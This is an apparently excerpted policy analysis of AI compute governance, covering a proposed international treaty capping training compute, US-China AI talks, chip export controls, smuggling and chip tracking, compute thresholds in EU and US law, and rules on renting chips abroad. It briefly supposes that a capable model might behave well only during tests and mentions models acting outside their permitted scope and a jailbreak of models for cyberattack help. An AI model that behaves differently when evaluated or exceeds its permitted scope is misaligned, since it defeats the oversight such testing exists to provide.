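Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty for this case. They note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and they consider even that unacceptable. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

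The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country, and either one could veto its decisions. The central rule would limit the compute anyone may use to train a model.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time for 16 H100s to reach the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | 24 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors approve and may monitor each run | nearly 7 years |
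| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from approved exceptions | no upper limit |

The times assume that chips run at 30% of their peak speed. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 took about 66 times as much compute as the treaty would allow, and Kimi K2.5 took about six times as much. People could keep using existing models but could use at most 10^23 FLOP to retrain them.

Governments would have to find the chips to enforce the limit. The treaty gives them 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, into declared sites that inspectors can visit. They would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP in writing at the site before it started, so either country could block a run in the other. Scher and colleagues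 insist on physical inspection because today's chips can't reliably report their activity remotely.

A limit on compute wouldn't hold back AI capabilities for long by itself, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit could match GPT-5 in a little under four years. At MIRI's rate for developers catching up, a 60-fold drop each year, it would take about a year, though catching up would be harder if nobody were making stronger models to copy.

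The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general AI systems more capable. Its authors think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. The research ban is probably the treaty's most controversial part, but without it the compute limit would have to keep falling until governments were monitoring home computers.

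*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes a similar ceiling but would adjust it differently. An international agency like the one for nuclear energy would set the limit and could lower it as algorithms improved. Chips would report their use directly to the agency, which would oversee running models as well as training them. That would cover developers who get more out of a model by letting it think longer. MIRI's treaty caps only training, and MIRI concedes that longer thinking could make its plan less effective if governments wait.

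### Objections to the treaty

Hidden chips are the most obvious practical problem, because inspectors would be looking for a quantity much smaller than their uncertainty about the total. A three-month training run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 430 H100s, and one the size of GPT-5's needs 28,000, while ChinaTalk's low and high estimates of China's compute differ by 3 million H100-equivalents.

Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, power consumption, informants and surprise inspections to find hidden chips. They set the limit below the level they consider dangerous, so someone with 430 hidden chips would break the treaty without coming close to superintelligence. Someone with 28,000 would be a bigger worry, but those chips would draw about 35 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide for long. Verification therefore looks difficult but not hopeless, provided that algorithms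 don't improve much in secret.

A government could also cheat openly, which is partly why Sullivan and Feldman expect such a deal to be fragile. A website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that no government that understood the danger would want to rush ahead, because its leaders would fear for their own lives (If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*). This argument applies only to governments that agree with MIRI about the danger. A government that put the chance of disaster at 10%, and expected to dominate the world otherwise, might well take the risk.

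Sullivan and Feldman also suggest that a deal between the US and China might be more viable if superintelligence is possible and easy to copy, because both would see the danger of it reaching terrorists and rogue states. If so, chip controls that make copying harder could weaken one of the two countries' shared reasons to agree.

Another criticism is that if a pause fails, both sides could race towards superintelligence much faster than if they had never paused. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this point about the AI Futures Project's pause plan, but it also applies to MIRI's. Forethought thinks this matters little to someone who is already 99% sure of extinction. But for someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a shortage of compute to prevent an explosive speed-up, a failed pause could make things much worse. MIRI's treaty would leave existing chips in place,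 which MIRI accepts could shorten the time a defector needs. The treaty's research ban would at least slow algorithmic progress in the meantime.

The authors acknowledge that the treaty would also mean giving up the American technological lead and some useful AI, and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. They also admit that the political will for their plan doesn't exist.

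### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about loss of control, but they have not agreed to limit compute or capability. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, in nearly identical official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no starting date for the channel, and that the two sides left open which incidents it covers and what they would have to tell each other.

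On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that his department also wrote the 16 November rule on rented chips, together with the National Security Council.

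At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. He added that this had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

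Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention specific limits on military systems, and neither side has published rules or a way to check them. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

In a marked change from September, Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

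The 2026 talks began with a measured lead of six or seven months, so modest talks like these don't require the large lead that Anthropic considers best for cooperation. Trump also gave the lead as a reason to share less, saying in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A treaty like MIRI's would require opening up far more.

### Which chip measures each argument needs

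The margin argument and the ceiling argument can both justify export controls, but they aim them at different countries.

| Where the control acts | To keep a margin over China | To enforce a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales to China | Refuse or limit them | Allow them to inspected sites if China joins |
| Chip sales to other countries | Stop resale to China | Refuse them to countries outside the treaty |
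| Chipmaking equipment | Keep it from China | Track all production, American included |
| Rented chips | Exclude Chinese customers | Check what every customer runs |
| Chips in American data centres | No limit needed | Register, inspect and limit training |

The last row matters most for loss of control. Anyone relying on a lead needs another reason to expect American companies to use it well, such as strict auditors or an agreement among the companies on pace. Export controls can give those companies more time, but a domestic rule would have to require them to use it.

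Controls on China today could make a ceiling easier to enforce later by leaving China with fewer chips for inspectors to find. But they could also make it harder if they push China to build its own chip industry, because more of its chips would then come from factories that foreigners can't easily track.

### Evidence that would favour one over the other

The most useful evidence would show whether safety work keeps up as models improve. Developers could run the same tests on each new model and report how often it acts outside its permitted scope, before and after they try to fix the problem. The margin argument would look much better if a few months of work reliably lowered that rate and it stayed down in the next, more capable model. If the rate kept rising despite longer pauses, the case for a ceiling would be stronger. A falling rate would not be conclusive, since a capable enough model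 might behave well only during tests.

How long safety fixes take matters as much as whether they work. If they take months, a lead of six to thirteen months is valuable, and chip controls that extend it are worthwhile. If they take five years or more, even the 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for is too short to stop AI development completely until they are ready.

American companies' behaviour will also test the argument that a lead gives developers time to work on safety. The crackdown on distillation and the new chip rules may widen the American lead over China to nine months or more. The lead is improving safety if companies then pause for longer and test more before release, but not if they keep the same schedule or release models faster.

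A ceiling depends more on whether inspections work. To test this, each government could let the other inspect one data centre and try to find training runs that the owner had disguised. The trial would cost little compared with the treaty and would fit MIRI's suggestion to start with transparency and confidence-building before any ban. If inspectors missed most of the disguised runs, neither government could safely accept a limit on its own developers.

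## Which danger does each existing chip policy reach?

No major government has set a capability ceiling, meaning a limit on how capable an AI system its own companies may build. Most existing chip policies restrict what China can buy. To judge a policy by its effects rather than its stated purpose, one can ask who has to obey it, what officials measure, whether the limit moves as AI improves, and which danger the policy reduces.

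### The basic chip controls

American exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and for most of these chips officials refuse by default. They measure a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is just under 16,000, well above the 4,800 at which the controls start. Chips with high performance for their size face lower limits, because a buyer could otherwise link several small ones.

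Since November 2023 the licence requirement has depended on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese firm also needs a licence for its data centre in Malaysia. BIS reminded exporters of this in May 2026, after a pause in enforcing some newer rules caused confusion, according to National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026).

The 4,800 performance threshold hasn't changed since 2023, while Nvidia's best chips have become several times faster. The gap in chip quality will therefore keep growing as long as the controls hold and China can't make better chips itself. This suits a government that wants the largest possible lead. But the threshold does almost nothing to stop a criminal group with one server, and it doesn't apply to chips in American laboratories, where a loss of control over AI would most likely begin.

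In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the controls have failed even against China. They say three years of tightening did not open a lasting gap between American and Chinese models, and may have helped to close the gap by forcing Chinese companies to develop cheaper methods. The gap did narrow, but nobody knows how narrow it would be if Chinese companies had been free to buy every chip they wanted. Five American companies still own about five times as much total compute as China.

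### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, officials consider applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800.

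The exporter must also certify that the chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, that exports will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need, and that the buyer screens its own customers. The exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and a laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.

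A volume cap also limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the shipments of that same product to American customers. The cap protects American buyers from shortages, but it doesn't hold the American lead in compute at two to one, because it compares H200s only with H200s. If American customers have bought two million H200s, China may buy one million. If the Americans then buy five million newer chips, China's allowance stays at one million. If they buy more H200s instead, it grows.

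In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, an Institute for Security and Technology memo, Tang and Tran (2026) cite an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s under the rule. That would be more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so a million of them would raise ChinaTalk's April estimate of China's compute from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to 3.8 million. The American advantage would fall from 5:1 to about 3.7:1. In the simple model used earlier, with growing budgets, that would shorten the lead from about seven months to just under six.

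Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the 25% charge comes from a separate presidential proclamation, issued the day after BIS released the rule. The charge is an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and exporters could normally ship them straight to China, but the testing requirement brings them into the United States first, where the tariff applies. If compute efficiency improves fourfold a year, about two months of progress offsets a 25% price rise, so the tariff raises revenue but hardly slows a large company, even if Chinese buyers pay all of it.

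BIS writes that the conditions should ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This is a weak aim, since China could draw level without breaching it. In a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the official in charge, Jeffrey Kessler, said that permitting the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Tang and Tran conclude that Washington hasn't decided whether to cap China's capability, slow its growth or merely influence how it develops.

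### What China has bought

Very few H200s have reached the Chinese mainland, mainly because Beijing held them back. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that an American official told Congress in late February that Nvidia had sold none. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, and still none had shipped. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, so the screening of buyers was looser than its wording suggests.

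*US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (The Standard, 2026) reports that Kessler told a House committee in July that exports had been "minimal". ByteDance and Tencent received some H200s in August, after China began issuing import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. That is hard to reconcile with the American rule, which still sets a presumption of denial when a Chinese company wants the chips for a data centre abroad.

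Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and another 600,000 were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to import them.

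Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that the $2.4 billion in sales covers all Hopper chips, not just the H200. If all of it had come from H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, Nvidia would have sold about 80,000, less than a tenth of the number Washington approved. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion at that price, so most of them can't be in the sales figure.

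The 50% cap therefore seems never to have limited shipments. The rule has so far added perhaps 3% to China's compute. If Beijing admitted the chips stored in Hong Kong, they would add about 21%, and Washington would have little say because American export law already treats Hong Kong as part of China.

Graylin and Rosenwasser take Beijing's reluctance as the clearest sign that China isn't racing towards human-level AI, since a country that wanted the best models above all else would take the better chip. Beijing might also be giving up some compute now so that Chinese chipmakers have customers. Tang and Tran favour a similar reading and doubt that selling H200s will keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

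As of December, the rule remains in force, but no shipments are under way. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chip when Trump approved the sale. It is now two generations behind, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, because Nvidia has advanced its best chips while the limit has not changed.

### Controls on the machines that make chips

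Equipment controls restrict toolmakers' sales to chip factories, based on how advanced a chip the machine or factory can produce. The United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan on these restrictions since 2022. The three governments can do a lot together, because the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89% of the value added in chipmaking equipment, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

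The evidence that these controls work is stronger than the evidence for most of the others. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) wrote that limits on equipment and memory had stopped China's main chip factories from making the parts of advanced AI chips at scale. Huawei's best-known AI chip, the 910C, relied on chips obtained illegally from Taiwan, and the committee considers its successor, the 910D, a step backward. The committee is not neutral, since it wants strict controls, but Epoch AI's independent forecast that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 supports its view.

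A fixed limit on equipment also produces a growing gap, because a factory that can't buy better machines falls further behind each time TSMC moves to a new generation. This effect is slow and can fade. American Action Forum notes that Western export controls during the Cold War delayed the other side's technology but didn't prevent it.

Existing restrictions still allow large sales of chipmaking equipment to China. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*. Congress is considering the Match Act, under which American officials would first negotiate with allies, then impose controls on foreign toolmakers whether or not those allies agree. An earlier draft would have banned companies from servicing restricted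 machines already in China. The current draft allows servicing with American permission, which is a significant concession because the machines need regular maintenance and a ban would have cut production at existing factories.

Existing chip controls don't affect a small group, except that they may slow the Chinese companies that publish open-weight models the group could use. They don't restrict American laboratories, but they keep most advanced chip production in a few countries, which would make a treaty like the one MIRI proposed easier to enforce.

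### Smuggling, and chips that report their location

Smuggling has brought far more computing power into China than the H200 rule has. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggling had supplied about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025.

In the best-known case of 2026, Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues summarise a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 it added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named. Such enforcement can stop a known dealer, but only after the chips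 have been shipped, and another dealer can open nearby.

The Chip Security Act would make exported chips easier to trace. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose among several mechanisms, including inspections of the buyer's site and chips that respond to a signal.

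The signalling method checks how far away a chip could be by timing its reply to a message from a trusted server. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within five milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres away, counting the trip there and back. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so he can only make the chip look further away than it is. The reply also has to carry a digital signature that only that chip can produce, or any computer in Malaysia could answer in its place.

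In practice the method locates a chip to within a few hundred miles, according to Tang and Tran. That is accurate enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but not a chip in a Hanoi data centre, which is about 90 miles from the Chinese border. They think the method is mainly useful for helping a small agency decide which chips to ask about first, such as those that stop responding or turn up in the wrong country.

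The industry said in March that such requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track chips, though they never put that in writing. Around the time of a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised cloud companies abroad to run Nvidia's location software, which American officials could audit. It has become hard to argue that tracking can't work.

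How well the bill would work depends on choices it leaves to officials. Rehman, who has no legal background, notes that it calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random. An owner who knows the date can borrow enough chips to pass. Nuclear inspectors rely on short notice to prevent similar deception.

Location tracking would probably help most against the rival state and small hostile states, both of which need thousands of chips. It wouldn't detect a criminal using eight chips in a permitted country, because the chips would report their country but not who was using them or for what. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, says "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". This would not cover chips that stay in the country, which include most of those that train frontier models.

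### Congressional review of licences

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say in chip sales to China. A House committee approved a version in January modelled on the review of arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). The committee's chairman proposed a later text in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026).

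In that text, BIS would have to send Congress each proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it. Officials would have to certify, among other things, that the sale wouldn't harm the American advantage over the buyer's country in total installed processing power. No other test in these policies measures the gap itself. A sale of a million H200s, which would cut the ratio from 5:1 to 3.7:1, ought to fail it. But the test would be difficult to apply honestly because estimates of China's compute vary widely.

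Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution. The president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the power is more likely to delay and publicise licences than to block them. The amendment would also cancel existing licences and refuse all new ones until the administration had sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

The amendment also sets fixed limits, banning the sale of any chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the ban would start at 4,800, so an older H200 could still get a licence although it is much faster than some of the new chips that would be banned. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just under American limits, and the lower threshold means it would gain nothing by designing a new one just under 21,000. BIS could not change the numbers until two years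 after the strategy was submitted, so the limits would again stay fixed while American chips improved.

All three bills are close to becoming law. In early December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include them in the annual defence bill, the last approval they needed before the final text, Eastland reports. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but had not yet passed this one. A month earlier the administration had given lawmakers technical advice without endorsing the measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland says the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one after the H200, for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues call the ban permanent.

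### Thresholds in training compute

The European Union, California and New York use compute to identify developers of very large models and put legal duties on them. Their laws don't restrict anyone's chips.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents, and those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses a similar threshold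 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

These are the only policies here that bind the leading American developers, so they are the only ones that directly address loss of control. They also help a little against misuse, because a developer that tests a model for dangerous skills may fix the problem before release. But they don't ban training or releasing a model merely because it exceeds the threshold, and they don't affect a rival's lead.

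The capability a developer can get from 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act's threshold, grows every year as algorithms improve, so a fixed limit in FLOP does not fix capability. A developer using the methods of August 2024, when the Act entered into force, would need more than 10^25 FLOP to match a later model trained just under the threshold.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | December 2026 | August 2029 |
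|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 3 times | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^27 |
| 6 times | 6.5 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^28 |

At the middle rate, a model that falls below the EU's presumption threshold today can be as capable as one that would have needed more than California's threshold of 10^26 operations in 2024. Among real models, GPT-5 is above the EU threshold, but Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as high on Epoch AI's index, is below it. The protein model ESM3 is also below it.

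Growing budgets have the opposite effect, bringing more developers over the threshold each year. A company whose largest training run used 10^24 FLOP, and which increases that fivefold a year, crosses the EU's threshold in about 17 months. Meanwhile, increasingly capable models fall below it. The threshold reliably identifies heavy spending, which was a fair guide to the frontier when legislators chose the number but will become a worse guide to danger.

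The laws partly address this. The European Commission can change its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and it can designate a model below that threshold if the model's abilities justify it. California's technology department has to recommend updates to the state's definitions every year. If regulators use these powers, compute becomes an easy first filter for choosing which models to examine, and tests then show what those models can do. Lowering the threshold to keep pace with the middle rate of algorithmic progress would require cutting it by two-thirds each year, and the rules would soon cover universities and small companies.

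### The attempt to control models directly

In June 2026 the US government tried restricting finished models instead of chips. On 12 June, BIS ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a reported "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

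Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the first American use of export controls on an AI model. The next day Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone in any country could download it. The government had reversed the ban on Fable 5 by 1 July. The same article reports that the administration also extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but it doesn't describe their terms.

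Of all the policies here, this order came closest to denying a fixed capability, because officials targeted a particular skill by acting on the models that had it. The models ran on computers that Anthropic could reach, so officials got a result within hours, which no chip control could have done, but nobody could have withdrawn GLM-5.2 in the same way.

Nationality is a poor way to identify dangerous users. The order applied to a Canadian hospital and, in principle, to Anthropic's own foreign engineers, but American criminals lost access only when Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Fixing the jailbreak, or limiting the hacking features to customers whom Anthropic had checked, would have addressed the danger more precisely. Graylin and Rosenwasser also think foreign customers learned from the episode that they could lose access to American AI overnight, which pushed them towards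 Chinese open-weight models. If so, the order may have increased the use of models whose safeguards nobody can enforce.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips also deleted a control on the weights of the most advanced models that was left over from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). By December there was no general export control on models.

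### The policies against the three dangers

Nearly all chip measures target a rival state, while the few rules that apply to the leading American developers concern testing and reporting.

| Policy and status, December 2026 | Misuse by small groups | A rival state's advantage | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls on China (in force) | Little effect, because one server can run a downloaded model | Large effect, because they limit China's total compute despite smuggling | Little effect, because American laboratories can still buy chips |
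| H200 rule (in force, shipments stopped) | No effect, because it concerns large sales to approved companies | Would shorten the American lead by about a month if China bought a million chips | Slightly harmful, because it reduces the leader's time to be careful |
| Equipment controls (in force; Match Act pending) | Little effect, apart from slowing Chinese open-weight developers | Large effect over years, because China makes few advanced chips | Indirect help, because a future treaty would have fewer factories to watch |
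| Action against smuggling (under way; Chip Security Act pending) | Little effect, because location doesn't reveal the user | Moderate to large effect, because smuggling supplied about a third of China's compute | Little effect, because chips in the United States would report nothing |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (pending) | No effect, because small groups don't apply for licences | Potentially large effect, because officials would have to consider the gap in total compute | No direct effect, because it doesn't limit American developers |
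| Compute thresholds (EU and California in force, New York from January 2027) | Some help, because developers must test large models, though capable small ones escape | No effect, because they don't restrict anyone's chips | Some help, because leading developers must assess risks and report incidents, but they can still build what they like |
| Export order on Anthropic's models (June 2026, ban on Fable 5 reversed) | Brief help, because attackers lost access, but similar open-weight models followed within months | Little effect, because Chinese users had models a few months behind | Little effect, because Anthropic could keep developing the models |

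## Should renting chips be controlled like buying them?

A Chinese company can train the same model on 10,000 rented chips in Malaysia as on 10,000 chips it owns, so a government that limits chip sales to keep a lead has good reason to limit large rentals too. Small rentals matter for misuse by small groups, and American rules don't restrict them. Renting has an advantage over selling, because the data center operator keeps the chips and can cut off a customer.

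### How Chinese companies came to rent

The headquarters rule that BIS issued in October 2023 covers chips exported to any country "for an entity" based in China or Macau. It didn't clearly stop a Malaysian company from buying H100s and renting them to a Chinese company. According to National Law Review (2026), demand for chips then fell in China and rose in nearby countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the world's ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest.

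Renting gave Chinese developers better chips than they could legally buy. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes them renting time in Southeast Asia on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington has never let them import. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models on Blackwell chips. If DePue is right, some of those chips may have been smuggled, but renting was the easier way to use them.

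BIS had long considered providing computing capacity a service that its regulations didn't cover, and it advised cloud companies accordingly. Export law developed around things that cross a border, such as a machine, a blueprint or a program, and a Chinese engineer who logs in to a Malaysian server receives none of these. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule was partly meant to restrict China's use of offshore data centres, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

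The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' access, over the internet or through a cloud service, to any item under its export rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS lobbied for the bill, but it hasn't become law. If it doesn't before a new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

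Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent, because the contracts are private. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that they rent about a million H100-equivalents, or 36% of China's total. The Institute for Progress expects the rented share to be a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh, citing Nikkei Asia. The two estimates are closer in absolute terms than in percentages, because a quarter of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the institute counted in October is about 1.15 million.

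If China lost all of that, its April total would fall from 2.8 million to 1.8 million, and the American advantage would rise from 5 to 1 to nearly 8 to 1. In the simple model used earlier, with growing budgets, the American lead would grow from about seven months to about nine. This gain is an upper limit, because Chinese companies would replace some of the rented chips with Huawei's or with smuggled ones. Even so, it is larger than the one-month loss from selling China a million H200s.

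### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, three days after its release. It controls transfers of the chips, since BIS has clear power over those. Anyone who exports, resells or passes on an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know it is going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The restricted countries are Macau and the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as coming from the country where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the rule by renting through its Singapore subsidiary.

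The rule also covers chips that left the United States years ago. BIS treats a change of use as a new transfer, even if nobody moves the chip. An operator in Thailand that bought its chips for Thai customers therefore needs a licence to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the requirement applies to whoever has the chips, even if they took no part in the original sale.

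Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition an operator would break by continuing without a licence. The threat seems to be that the operator will get no more American chips. That should deter a company that plans to grow, but one content with its present hardware might take the risk.

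BIS promises to judge applications case by case, whereas it refuses most direct sales of advanced chips to China by default. The rule could therefore end most large rentals or allow many of them, depending on how officials use their discretion.

BIS adds up the chips at all "linked data centers", so operators can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Sites count as linked if they share work and data as one system, even if their only connection is digital.

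To show that it didn't know about a forbidden use, a chip seller must get records of the data centre's checks on its customers. These "know your customer" checks must establish whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, because BIS wants to prevent Chinese firms from hiding behind spin-offs and reorganisations. If a data centre won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping.

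The one exception is for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. BIS doesn't think these pose the same threat. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system may only rank, filter or suggest, so a program that generates new content doesn't qualify. The exception spares online shops and social media companies, some of which also train frontier models. The same chips can run recommender systems and train frontier models, so the exception relies on operators finding out what their customers run.

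The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight, shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, except in transactions that involve only preapproved companies. Rental businesses could move to a country that isn't on the list, such as Norway or South Africa, which early press reports had included. The 12 million limit would still apply there, but officials would not review each shipment. BIS might penalise countries that tolerate evasion, with measures including import restrictions and a worse status under American export rules, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

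The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States. National Law Review explains that BIS is regulating exports and transfers abroad, and that a chip installed in Texas has never been exported. The 12 million limit still applies to data centres that American companies run abroad. An American cloud company therefore needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer from its site in Malaysia, but the rule doesn't require one if it rents them out from Texas. This is a strange gap in a policy of keeping a lead, since the Chinese developer gets the same model either way.

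### What 12 million TPP allows

TPP is speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by bit length, so 12 million TPP at 16 bits is 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP a second. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is 757 H100s. For Nvidia's newer B300, the limit is 222 chips.

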